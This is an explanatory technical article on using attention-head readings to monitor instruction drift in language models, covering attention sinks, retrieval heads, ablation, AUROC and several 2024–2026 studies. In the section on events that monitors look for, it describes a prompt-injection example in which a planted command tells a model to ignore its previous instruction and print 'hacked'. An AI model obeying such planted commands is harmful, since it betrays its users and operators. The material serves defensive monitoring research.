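# Choosing Which Attention Heads to Monitor for Instruction Drift

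## Attention heads and instruction drift

Instruction drift is a language model's growing failure to follow instructions that are still in its context, the text it takes as input. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a language model and starts every conversation with an instruction to answer only in French. The user writes in English. The chatbot's first replies are in French, but several turns later one is in English, even though the instruction is still in the context.

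Xiang (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. The system prompt told Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, to reply in French, while the user kept asking in English for the next chapter. Over 32 conversations of eight turns, the French share of the replies fell from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 afterwards, and 78% of the conversations stayed in French throughout. Only part of the failure is drift, since some of the first replies were already not in French. Much stronger models also drift from other instructions. In one lapse reported in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product above $50 and recommended $349 headphones eight turns later. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, compliance falls even when the user sets a single constraint at the very start.

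Drift becomes visible in the text only after the model has produced a bad reply. An operator would rather have an earlier warning from inside the model, and one candidate is the amount of attention on the instruction. Attention here is an exactly defined quantity that the model computes in many places.

### One head, four tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Tokens exchange information nowhere else, so whatever the instruction contributes to a later word has to travel through some head, either directly or by way of tokens in between. There are many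 heads to choose from. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 1,024 heads, and its 405B sibling has 126 layers and 16,128 heads, by the count in Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

The design goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. Roughly, the query describes what would be relevant at this position, the key is what other positions match against, and the value is the content that a match passes on. In one line:

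Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, stacked into tables, and dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key. The product QKᵀ gives every query a score against every key. The softmax function then raises e to each score and divides by the total, producing positive attention weights that sum to 1. A chatbot's model also blocks every token from attending to later ones.

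Here is the calculation for one head with made-up numbers. The context has four tokens: a start marker, "French" and "only" (which together form a very short system prompt), and the user's "Hello". The model is about to write its reply, so we need the query of the last token, "Hello". Let this query be (2, 0, 1, 1). It has four components, so dₖ is 4 and its square root is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value |
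|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| French | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | (4, 0) |
| only | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 | (2, 1) |
| Hello | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | (0, 3) |

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, or about (0.98, 0.72). The model combines this with the outputs of the layer's other heads and adds the result to the vector for "Hello". Dividing by the square root keeps the weights from concentrating too heavily on a few tokens. Without it, the start marker's weight would be 0.78 instead of 0.53, and the effect would be far stronger with the longer queries of real models. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because very large scores reduce the softmax's gradient to almost zero, which hinders learning.

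### The instruction share

The instruction share is the sum of a head's attention weights on the instruction or system prompt, and it runs from 0 to 1. For the head above, it is 0.197 + 0.072, or about 0.27. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked this share while a model conversed. Their benchmark included the instruction "Always reply in French". The share declined from turn to turn, but they cautioned that this showed only that the decline and the drift occur together.

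The instruction share can fall even when the instruction matches the query as well as before. In the example, adding four more user tokens that each score as high as "Hello" lowers the share from 0.27 to 0.15, because more tokens divide the same total. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the share is low will therefore tend to raise it in any long conversation, whether or not the model has stopped complying.

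The start marker took more than half of the attention in the example but contributed about 0.05 to each number in the output. Real models show the same pattern. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the excess has to go somewhere, and the first token is visible from every later position. The token's meaning hardly matters, since the model worked almost as well when they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks.

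Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that shows how a sink is useful. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is so small that the head adds almost nothing. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, also found that the first token's values in Llama 3 8B are much smaller than those of other tokens. They found sinks in about 99% of heads in both the base and chat versions of that model, counting a head if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. Sinks seem to get stronger with model size. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues counted 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B model.

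This complicates measuring instruction share in two ways. A low share may mean that a head is attending to something other than the instruction, or that it is idle. The sink is also usually at the start of the system prompt, so counting it can change the share a lot. In the example, including the start marker raises the instruction share from 0.27 to 0.80, and most of that 0.80 has nothing to do with French. Excluding the marker may not be enough, since Xiang found that delimiters inside the prompt can also act as sinks.

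One way around this is to divide the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the user's data, which gives 0.58 in the example. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) use this ratio in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. They note that the public code of an earlier detector also computes it, although the paper on that detector describes the plain sum. Numbers from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when both are called attention to the instruction.

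### Three events that monitors look for

Not many of the experiments on attention monitors concern drift in the sense of the French chatbot. Their targets fall into three groups.

Gradual drift happens over a dialogue without anyone trying to cause it. Li and colleagues measured it by letting two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they put a test question to one copy in place of the other's message. For the French instruction, a language-detection program then scored the answer. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service-style agents in Southeast Asian languages, similarly reports that the agents' turns in the wrong language fit a build-up over the conversation better than a constant error rate.

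In prompt injection, instructions planted in the data suddenly divert a model from its task. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) gives the example of a model told to judge the attitude of a sentence. In place of the sentence, the model receives a command to ignore the previous instruction and print "hacked". Kawasaki and Lee study the indirect form, in which the command is in an email or web page that an AI agent opens while working, and the user may never see it.

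The remaining event is contextual hallucination, an answer that the context does not support. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a model gets facts wrong even though its context contains the correct ones, for instance in an article it has to summarize. By their count, only about half of the news summaries from Llama 2 7B were free of such errors.

Instruction drift is a different failure from hallucination and prompt injection, so a detector built for one can't be assumed to work for another. Suppose a chatbot is told to answer in French. If it summarizes a contract in perfect French but invents a clause, it has hallucinated without drifting. A correct summary in English is drift without hallucination. Prompt injection also gives the heads a competing instruction to attend to, often a bluntly worded one, while drift may involve only a long context with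 a lot of English in it.

The measurements differ as well. Hung and colleagues take a single reading at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to write. Chuang and colleagues average over a stretch of the answer and compare attention per token on the given context with that on the words the model has just produced, so they do not measure attention to the instruction separately. Evidence that a method detects one event is a reason to try it on another, but not much more. Even within prompt injection, Kawasaki and Lee found that a detector that did well on short, simple attacks was close to guessing on most models when the attack arrived inside an agent's tool output.

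### Three ways to combine the heads

Each token a model writes has one instruction share per head. A 200-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B therefore gives 204,800 numbers, which a monitor has to reduce to something like a single score.

The simplest method is to average over every head in the model with equal weight. This requires no choices and no examples of failure, but it dilutes changes that occur in only a few heads. If ten heads out of 1,024 each lose 0.40 of instruction share when the model drifts from its instructions, and the rest don't change, the average falls by only 0.004, which ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide. If the change is spread over most of the heads, averaging is a good way to cancel their individual noise.

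Another method is to monitor only a few selected heads. Hung and colleagues look for heads whose instruction share falls reliably under a simple attack, and average over those heads alone. Suppose a toy model has four heads, whose shares go from 0.60, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.20, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.07 when the model stops following its instruction. The average over all four falls from 0.20 to 0.11, while the first head's share falls from 0.60 to 0.20. But somebody has to find that head using some set of examples, and it may not be the right head for a different prompt or model.

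The last method learns a weight for each head from labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues do this with logistic regression, which multiplies each head's reading by its weight and converts the sum into a probability. Kawasaki and Lee point out that choosing a few heads is equivalent to restricting the weights to 1 and 0, which ignores differences in reliability among the chosen heads. It also excludes heads whose share goes up. In the toy model, a learned detector could give the third and fourth heads negative weights to use their small rises. However, a detector with a thousand adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in a few hundred training examples.

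Monitoring attention heads requires access to the attention weights, which means running the model oneself. Fast attention software does not return these weights, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) had to use a slower implementation for its experiments. The Qwen model it tests has full attention only in every fourth layer, and an average over "all heads" in such a model covers only those layers.

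### Ablation and AUROC

Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. For the head in the worked example, one could replace its output (0.98, 0.72) with zeros and check whether the replies are still in French. If they are, the model did not need that head to follow the instruction, even if the head attended strongly to it.

When ablating a head does spoil the French, the result is harder to interpret, because the head may have been keeping the whole network stable rather than carrying the instruction. Removing something can badly damage a model's output even if its content is irrelevant. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a long book with only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Those four tokens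 were attention sinks, and replacing them with line breaks worked nearly as well. A sensible check after ablating a head is to see whether other abilities fail at the same time.

Most of the detector results are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a monitor might give three drifted replies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three faithful replies scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The drifted reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a drifted and a faithful reply (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

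The measure does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. It also does not depend on how common drift is, so it can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies have drifted, and at some threshold a monitor catches nine of them but also flags a tenth of the other 990. It would raise 99 false alarms and nine correct ones.

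## Attention averaged over the whole model

The whole-model average is the baseline that any chosen set of heads has to beat. The idea is that as a conversation gets longer, the model attends less to its instruction and therefore follows it less. Li and colleagues measured both the drift and the attention in 2024.

### Two chatbots in conversation

They wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, covering the language the chatbot speaks, the character it plays, the format of its answers, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. Each prompt came with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1, so no person or other language model had to judge it. For example, they told the chatbot to be very happy and always respond with lots of joy, then asked about its most disappointing experience. A sentiment-analysis program measured how positive the answer was.

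For each conversation, the researchers gave one randomly chosen system prompt to each of two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open chat model from 2023. One copy played the user and opened with a stock question, such as what the other thought of celebrity culture. After all eight rounds were over, they went back and asked the test question at each round, so the test answers could not affect the conversation.

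Over 200 conversations, the average score fell as the rounds went on. The chatbot also began to follow the other copy's instruction, though it had seen only the messages written under that instruction. For example, a chatbot with the French prompt might become more cheerful by talking to a cheerful one. The researchers tested whether the other copy's system prompt had caused the drift by removing it, and concluded that it had not. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

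### One head of LLaMA2-7B

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues generated 12 conversations with the much smaller LLaMA2-7B and computed the instruction share for every token the chatbot wrote. The share stayed almost constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If attention simply spread evenly over a longer text, the share would decline smoothly, even within a reply, because the chatbot's own tokens also lengthen the text.

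Their explanation uses a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks, in which the vectors of the system prompt all lie in a narrow cone. Under some assumptions about the heads, they proved that the tokens the model generates stay close to that cone. A user's message can contain vectors that point elsewhere, which widens the cone. This would fit a plateau in the instruction share during each reply and a drop after each user message, although the proof covers only the directions of the vectors, not the share itself.

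The published plot shows attention for a single head, the 11th in the 24th layer, rather than an average over all 1,024 heads in the model. The other heads may behave quite differently. The drift results come from a different model, ten times larger, so the plot does not show attention falling in the conversations where compliance fell.

The paper's proposed remedy, split-softmax, is better evidence that attention matters. It raises the system prompt's share of attention in every head to a power k between 0 and 1, then scales down the remaining weights so that the total is still 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.50 and a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but somewhat lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt before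 user messages, though repetition did better late in the conversation. Changing attention can therefore change compliance, but because split-softmax acts on every head at once, the result doesn't show which heads made the difference or whether attention averaged over all heads would have warned of drift.

### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift can level off. If it came from attention that keeps thinning, it should keep getting worse. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B play customers with fixed goals in simulated retail and airline conversations. At each turn, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

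The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early turns to late ones. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A judge model's ratings of the replies rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium. They fit a straight line, ΔD = a + bD, to the change in divergence D from one turn to the next. If b is negative, a high divergence tends to come back down, and the process settles at −a/b. With reminders, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for the 70B model.

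The negative slopes are weaker evidence than they look. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed level, with no influence from the previous turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the expected slope would be exactly −1. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of that. The data suggest a stable level, but not necessarily a force that pulls the model back to it.

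Drift can also level off at a bad level. If a chatbot wrongly answers half its messages in English from the third turn onwards, it is no longer drifting further, but its operator would still want to know. Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also only a proxy for breaking an instruction, since a model can follow the instruction in different words from GPT-4.1's.

### Drift in newer models

Measurements from 2026 are mixed on how much conversation length matters. In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR*, compliance with a single constraint fell by an average of 26% across 11 models between the first turn and the last. The decline for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was at most 12%. The average decline was 38% when the user gave three constraints at the start, and 63% when the user added them one at a time.

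Some of the fall in compliance may not be drift, because when a conversation outgrew a model's context, the oldest turns dropped out, along with any instructions in them. But compliance also fell by 27% in a version where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

Shorter conversations can show no decline. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations of four to ten user turns. Length had no detectable effect, and the models kept constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final answer. They did worse when a task had several constraints, meeting every constraint in 33.4% of tasks with one and 12.5% of tasks with three. The models wrote only the final reply, so it could not be affected by earlier lapses of their own.

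Voice agents seem to be more sensitive to conversation length. In *IHBench* (2026), where they have to follow set workflows, 24 of 26 configurations did worse later in the conversation. The odds of success fell by about 3% per turn on average, and by about 5% for open-weight models.

Drift can also begin almost immediately. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints, such as limits on resources. Over six turns, the user pressed for changes like making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation.

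The models could nearly always restate the constraints correctly, yet many of their final proposals didn't comply. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. In most of these runs, the model stretched a constraint rather than clearly violating it. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the rate was higher for every model.

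For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second, and then only to 86.8% by the fifth. It did not jump this way when the user just wrote "Continue." Even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, so length is an unlikely cause. Kruthof notes that some of the effect may be the model adapting to the latest request. The plateau partly fits the account by Dongre and colleagues, but reminders were less dependable here. Returning to the brief during the conversation reduced the rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but hardly changed it for Llama 3.3 70B.

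*ToolTurns* (2026) reports a similar early drop in task success for tool-using agents, with every model losing more at the first follow-up request than at the second.

### Dilution

Suppose a head attends evenly to everything in its context. With n tokens, each one gets 1/n of the attention. After t more tokens, a prompt of P tokens therefore has an instruction share of

P / (P + t)

A 200-token prompt receives half of the attention after another 200 tokens, and a tenth when the context reaches 2,000 tokens. Its share halves each time the context doubles.

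Real heads are not even, but the formula is easy to extend. If e raised to the score is on average r times as large for prompt tokens as for later ones, the instruction share is rP / (rP + t). For a 200-token prompt:

| Context length in tokens | Share with even attention | Share if prompt tokens count five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
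| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 8,000 | 0.025 | 0.11 |

A head that favors the prompt starts by giving it a larger share of its attention, but that share still shrinks as text accumulates. For the share to stay constant while t doubles, r must double too. In the plot by Li and colleagues, r must have risen in roughly this way during each reply, perhaps because the chatbot's new tokens attracted very little of that head's attention.

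Dilution does appear in averages over real models. *LongGuard* (2026) averaged attention over all heads and layers in the safety filters it examined. Attention to a short harmful passage shrank as the surrounding text grew, but it did not shrink when the longer text repeated the passage.

However, dilution does not fully explain drift. In *SEQUOR*, compliance returned to about its first-turn level whenever the user replaced the old constraint with a new one, even at turn 41. If attention were spread evenly, the new constraint would have received no more of it than an equally long constraint from the first turn. So a small share of the context does not by itself stop a model from following an instruction. Xiang, who derives a similar dilution result, also considers attention weights an unreliable guide to whether the prompt still affects the model.

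### Three heads out of 1,024

Suppose that only three of a model's 1,024 heads respond to drift, and the instruction share of each falls from 0.60 to 0.20. The average over all heads then falls by 3 × 0.40 / 1,024, or about 0.0012.

Meanwhile, the conversation has grown from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. If the other heads attend roughly evenly across tokens, their attention to a 200-token prompt has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. That drop is about forty times as large as the one from drift, and it would also happen in a compliant conversation. For drift to lower the average as much, attention to the prompt would have to fall by 0.40 in each of 128 heads.

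Comparing only conversations of the same length removes this problem, but the signal may still be too small. Suppose the average is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.01. A shift of 0.0012 then gives an AUROC of about 0.53, hardly better than guessing. If 46 heads shifted instead of three, the AUROC would be about 0.90. An average over just the three heads would have an AUROC above 0.99, even if its standard deviation were ten times as large. These numbers are invented, and the number of heads that shift in a real model has to be measured.

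Attention sinks are another source of variation. *FocuSFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on long texts, measured 30.1% of the attention on five tokens at the start, compared with 13.5% on the system prompt, user prompt and tool responses combined. If the sink's share rose by one percentage point, to 31.1%, and all other tokens lost attention in proportion, an average instruction share of 0.10, not counting the sink, would fall by about 0.0014, which is more than the three heads contributed.

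To correct for length, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) finds, for each head, the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of the attention. It then divides the constraint's share of that set by its share of the whole context. If a constraint makes up 15% of the set but 5% of the context, the score is 3.

This can overcorrect. If a head keeps attending to the same tokens while the context doubles, its score doubles even though its behavior hasn't changed. The three heads also still make up 0.3% of the average after the correction.

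### When an average can still work

A whole-model average works best on short inputs of similar length, where dilution affects every case about equally. A service that runs one fixed system prompt on short user messages comes close to these conditions, as do the prompt-injection tests by Hung and colleagues. Their tests include an all-head average, which a later section compares with their chosen heads.

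Even with the effect of length removed, averaged attention may not distinguish failure from compliance. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for one-word answers while forbidding the most natural one, such as the capital of France without the word "Paris". All 2,500 prompts were short and had a single turn. Rana measured attention just before the answer and averaged it over heads and layers. Among the prompts where the forbidden word was most likely without the instruction, its mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

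Other measurements inside the model did differ between failures and successes. In the last layer, the feed-forward network promoted the forbidden word more when the model failed, and the attention heads together suppressed it less. The instruction also raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. Average attention did not separate the two outcomes, but some single heads might have, since Rana did not test them individually.

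An average can also work when many heads shift together, and single heads may then be noisier. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compared attention with the effect of blocking groups of four layers. Blocking groups with more attention on the name tokens being studied tended to change the model's behavior more, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 13 groups. For individual heads, the amount of attention was a poor guide.

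Averaging over a few layers is a possible compromise. Four layers of a model with 32 heads per layer contain 128 heads. If these include all three heads from the example, the average falls by about 0.009 instead of 0.0012. But finding the right layers takes examples of drift, just as choosing heads does.

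## Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads find relevant text in a long context and help copy it into the output. They are an obvious place to start when choosing a few heads to monitor, because their function is already known and examples of drift are slow to collect. If a chatbot has to end every message with a sentence from its system prompt, some heads must fetch that sentence, and a monitor could check whether they do.

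### The needle test

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads without any examples of drift. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers, a test known as needle in a haystack. While the model wrote its answer, they recorded which token each head attended to most. A head copies a token if its most-attended token is in the hidden sentence and is also the token that the model is writing at that moment. The retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that the head copies:

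retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence, and g is the set of tokens that the head copies.

Suppose the hidden sentence is "The best sandwich in town is at Rosa's on Elm", each word is one token, and the model repeats the sentence word for word. One head puts its highest attention weight on the word being copied every time except when the model writes "is", when the highest weight is on the start marker. Its score is 9/10, or 0.9. Another head copies only "Rosa's" and "Elm", so its score is 0.2.

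A head gets credit for copying a token only if it attends to that token more than to any other. A head that gives "Elm" 0.30 of its attention and every other token less gets credit, while a head that gives "Elm" 0.45 and the start marker 0.50 gets none, even though it attends more to "Elm". Since most heads have a strong attention sink, the score may miss some that do useful copying.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three hidden sentences, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions in the text. They averaged each head's score over the tests and called heads with an average above 0.1 retrieval heads. This threshold is a convention, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats it as an adjustable setting.

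A head can average a score of 0.1 by copying one word in ten every time, or by copying the whole sentence in one test out of ten. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues also counted how often each head copied at least one token. In every test, 12 heads did so in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, and 36 did in Yi-6B-200K. These heads look like the best to monitor, because they were active whatever the hidden sentence was. Weaker heads copied only certain words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the active heads change from one generated token to the next.

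In every model that Wu and colleagues tested, about 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold, which would be 31 to 61 heads in a model with 1,024. Between 45% and 73% of heads had a score of exactly zero. Chat fine-tuning changed the scores little, with correlations above 0.8 between base models and their variants. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found a similar share of retrieval heads in a set of models that included some newer ones, from 4.1% in Llama 2 7B to 8.5% in OLMo-2 7B.

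Bayram used a quicker score, which checks whether a head's top token is in the hidden sentence when the model is about to answer. The heads selected this way overlapped with those selected by a stricter copying score by 47% for OLMo-2 and only 22% for Qwen2.5-7B. Which heads a monitor tracks as a model's "retrieval heads" therefore depends quite a lot on the test used to select them.

### Retrieval heads and random heads

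When Wu and colleagues ablated the top 50 retrieval heads, every model's score on new needle tests fell below 50 out of 100. Ablating 50 random heads lowered scores much less. In Bayram's experiment, OLMo-2 went from finding the hidden passphrase every time to never finding it when its 87 retrieval heads were removed, while removing 87 random heads made no difference.

This is a little circular, since the same kind of test selected the heads. Questions about documents are a fairer check. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, so that the model being tested could not have memorized the answers. They report two reductions in the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, after ablating retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2: 9.2% and 23.1%. Ablating random heads had no significant effect.

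They also tested the model on a broad exam, math word problems and questions that require combining several facts. When it answered directly, neither kind of ablation had much effect, presumably because it relied on knowledge stored in its feed-forward layers. When it reasoned step by step, ablating the retrieval heads hurt its performance significantly, and it overlooked information in the question. Step-by-step reasoning has to refer back to the input repeatedly, so these heads should also be active at more of the tokens available to a monitor.

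*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) describes a system that uses retrieval heads to monitor whether an AI agent is using the records of earlier tasks in its prompt. Ablating the top ten retrieval heads of Qwen2.5-7B, or the top five of Llama 3.1 8B, removed much of the benefit of these records, while ablating random heads had little effect. The system monitors the top five heads of each model. Applying the same method to a system prompt instead of the records would give something like a drift monitor, provided that the agent uses its instructions in the same way as its records.

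### Three failure patterns

Ablation shows that a model needs certain heads, but monitoring requires knowing how those heads behave when an intact model fails. Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of error in the needle test. One of their hidden sentences said that the best way to spend time in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

In incomplete retrieval, the heads miss part of the target, so the answer might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. In wrong extraction, the heads are active but attend to an irrelevant passage, and the model answers from it. In hallucination, the heads attend mostly to the first token of the input, which is usually an attention sink, and the model makes something up, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

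The errors changed as the researchers ablated more heads, starting with the strongest. Answers first became incomplete, typically once the heads with scores above 0.4 were gone, and hallucinations became common later. Even together, the weaker heads seem to hold only part of the sentence. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) compared errors caused by ablation with those the intact model makes in long answers and found them similar, with incomplete answers the most common in both. That makes it more plausible that natural errors involve the same heads, although similar errors can have different causes.

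Each pattern may call for a different alarm in a chatbot. Incomplete retrieval would appear as attention to only part of an instruction, such as the customer's name but not the order number that should follow it. A monitor has to measure attention to each part of the instruction separately to detect this, because the instruction's total share of attention could still be high.

Wrong extraction is harder to catch. If the system prompt contains both last year's and this year's prices, a head that attends to the wrong list has the same instruction share as one that attends to the right list. Catching the error would require specifying which tokens are correct at that point in the reply.

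Attention to the first token is the easiest of the three to measure and to misread. In a needle test, researchers know that the model should be retrieving something. But in an ordinary conversation, most words don't require copying from the system prompt, and a head with nothing to copy normally attends to the first token.

Suppose a 200-token reply ends with a ten-token sentence from the system prompt. A retrieval head has an instruction share of 0.60 while the model writes that sentence and 0.02 the rest of the time, so its average over the reply is 0.049. If the head stays idle throughout, the average is 0.02. Over the last ten tokens alone, the averages are 0.60 and 0.02. A monitor that measures only those tokens gets a far larger signal, but only after the model has written 95% of the reply.

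### Scoring heads by relevance

The copying score misses heads that find the right text when the model paraphrases it. Suppose a manual says a battery lasts "eleven hours" and the model writes "11 hours". A head may have attended strongly to "eleven", but the score doesn't count this because the two tokens differ.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by their attention from the question to the passages that are relevant to it:

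QRscore = (1 / |q|) × the sum of the attention weights from every question token to every token in the relevant passages

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question. If a head's attention from the question's tokens to the battery passage averages 0.30, the head's score is 0.30, whatever the model writes afterward. The method requires labels for the relevant passages but no written answers. The top-scoring heads are called QRHeads, and just 70 questions about long chat histories were enough to find them.

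In Llama 3.1 8B, only eight of the top 32 QRHeads were also among the top 32 heads by copying score. Ablating the 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Ablating the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they were selected using the needle test and the QRHeads were selected using a different task.

Zhang and colleagues also compared chosen heads with an average over the whole model, which is close to the comparison that matters for a drift monitor. They ranked the messages in long chat histories by how much attention each received from the question, then measured recall, the share of needed messages that ranked near the top.

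| Heads used for the ranking | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | Recall, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 heads with the best copying scores | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 QRHeads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

A small, well-chosen set of heads gave a cleaner signal than the average over all heads, but sixteen random heads did worse than that average. Part of QRHeads' advantage comes from the new score itself. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the needle test instead of chat histories, recall was 83.4 for Llama and 79.7 for Qwen, both higher than with the copying score.

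The ranking method also corrects for passages that attract attention regardless of the question. It replaces the question with "N/A", measures the attention again and subtracts the result from the original measurement. A drift monitor could similarly compare each reading with the same head's usual reading at that context length, which would remove some of the dilution.

Attention-based scores may select heads that match words rather than meaning. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected heads with a closely related score, the attention from question tokens to the answer in the text. Ablating 16 of these heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on long-text questions from 82.5 to 54.4, while ablating 23 random sets from the same layers left a median score of 79.3. But the selected heads worked largely by looking up the question's own tokens in the text. In Llama and Mistral they attended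 just after a matching token, and in Qwen2.5 to the matching token itself.

These retrieval heads found the first statement in a chain where each variable passes its value to the next, because that statement contained the value in the question. They missed the later statements. When the researchers supplied all five statements, Llama's score rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so the model could use the statements but had trouble finding them.

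However, the same heads beat keyword search on a test where the question and the answer passage share no words. They scored 34.8 on texts of 8,000 tokens, against 9.0 for keyword search, but only 5.5 at 128,000 tokens. *HeadMem* processes the question separately from the text, so the heads might find more in normal use. QRHeads probably catch some paraphrases, but word overlap seems to help them a lot.

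### Reading the heads at every token

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses QRHeads during generation. Before each new token, the method runs the model only through its middle layers, where most of these heads are, and averages these heads' attention to each token in the context. It smooths these averages over recent steps, then selects the most-attended tokens until they account for at least 95% of the smoothed attention or their number reaches 8,192. It then runs the full model to generate the next token, adding log β (β > 1) to the selected tokens' attention scores in every head.

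Adding log β to a score multiplies its exponential by β. If the selected tokens had 0.10 of a head's attention and β is 2, their share rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90), or about 0.18. Split-softmax, which Li and colleagues used to reduce drift, also raises attention in every head, but it always favors the system prompt, whereas DySCO chooses the tokens again at each step.

With contexts of 128,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points (22%) on MRCR, which requires finding one conversation among many similar ones. The gain was 6.7 points (18%) on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long documents, and 3.5 points on CLIPPER, where the model judges whether claims about whole books are true. The extra pass adds about 60% to the computation for each new token, but this is small compared with the computation needed to read such a long input.

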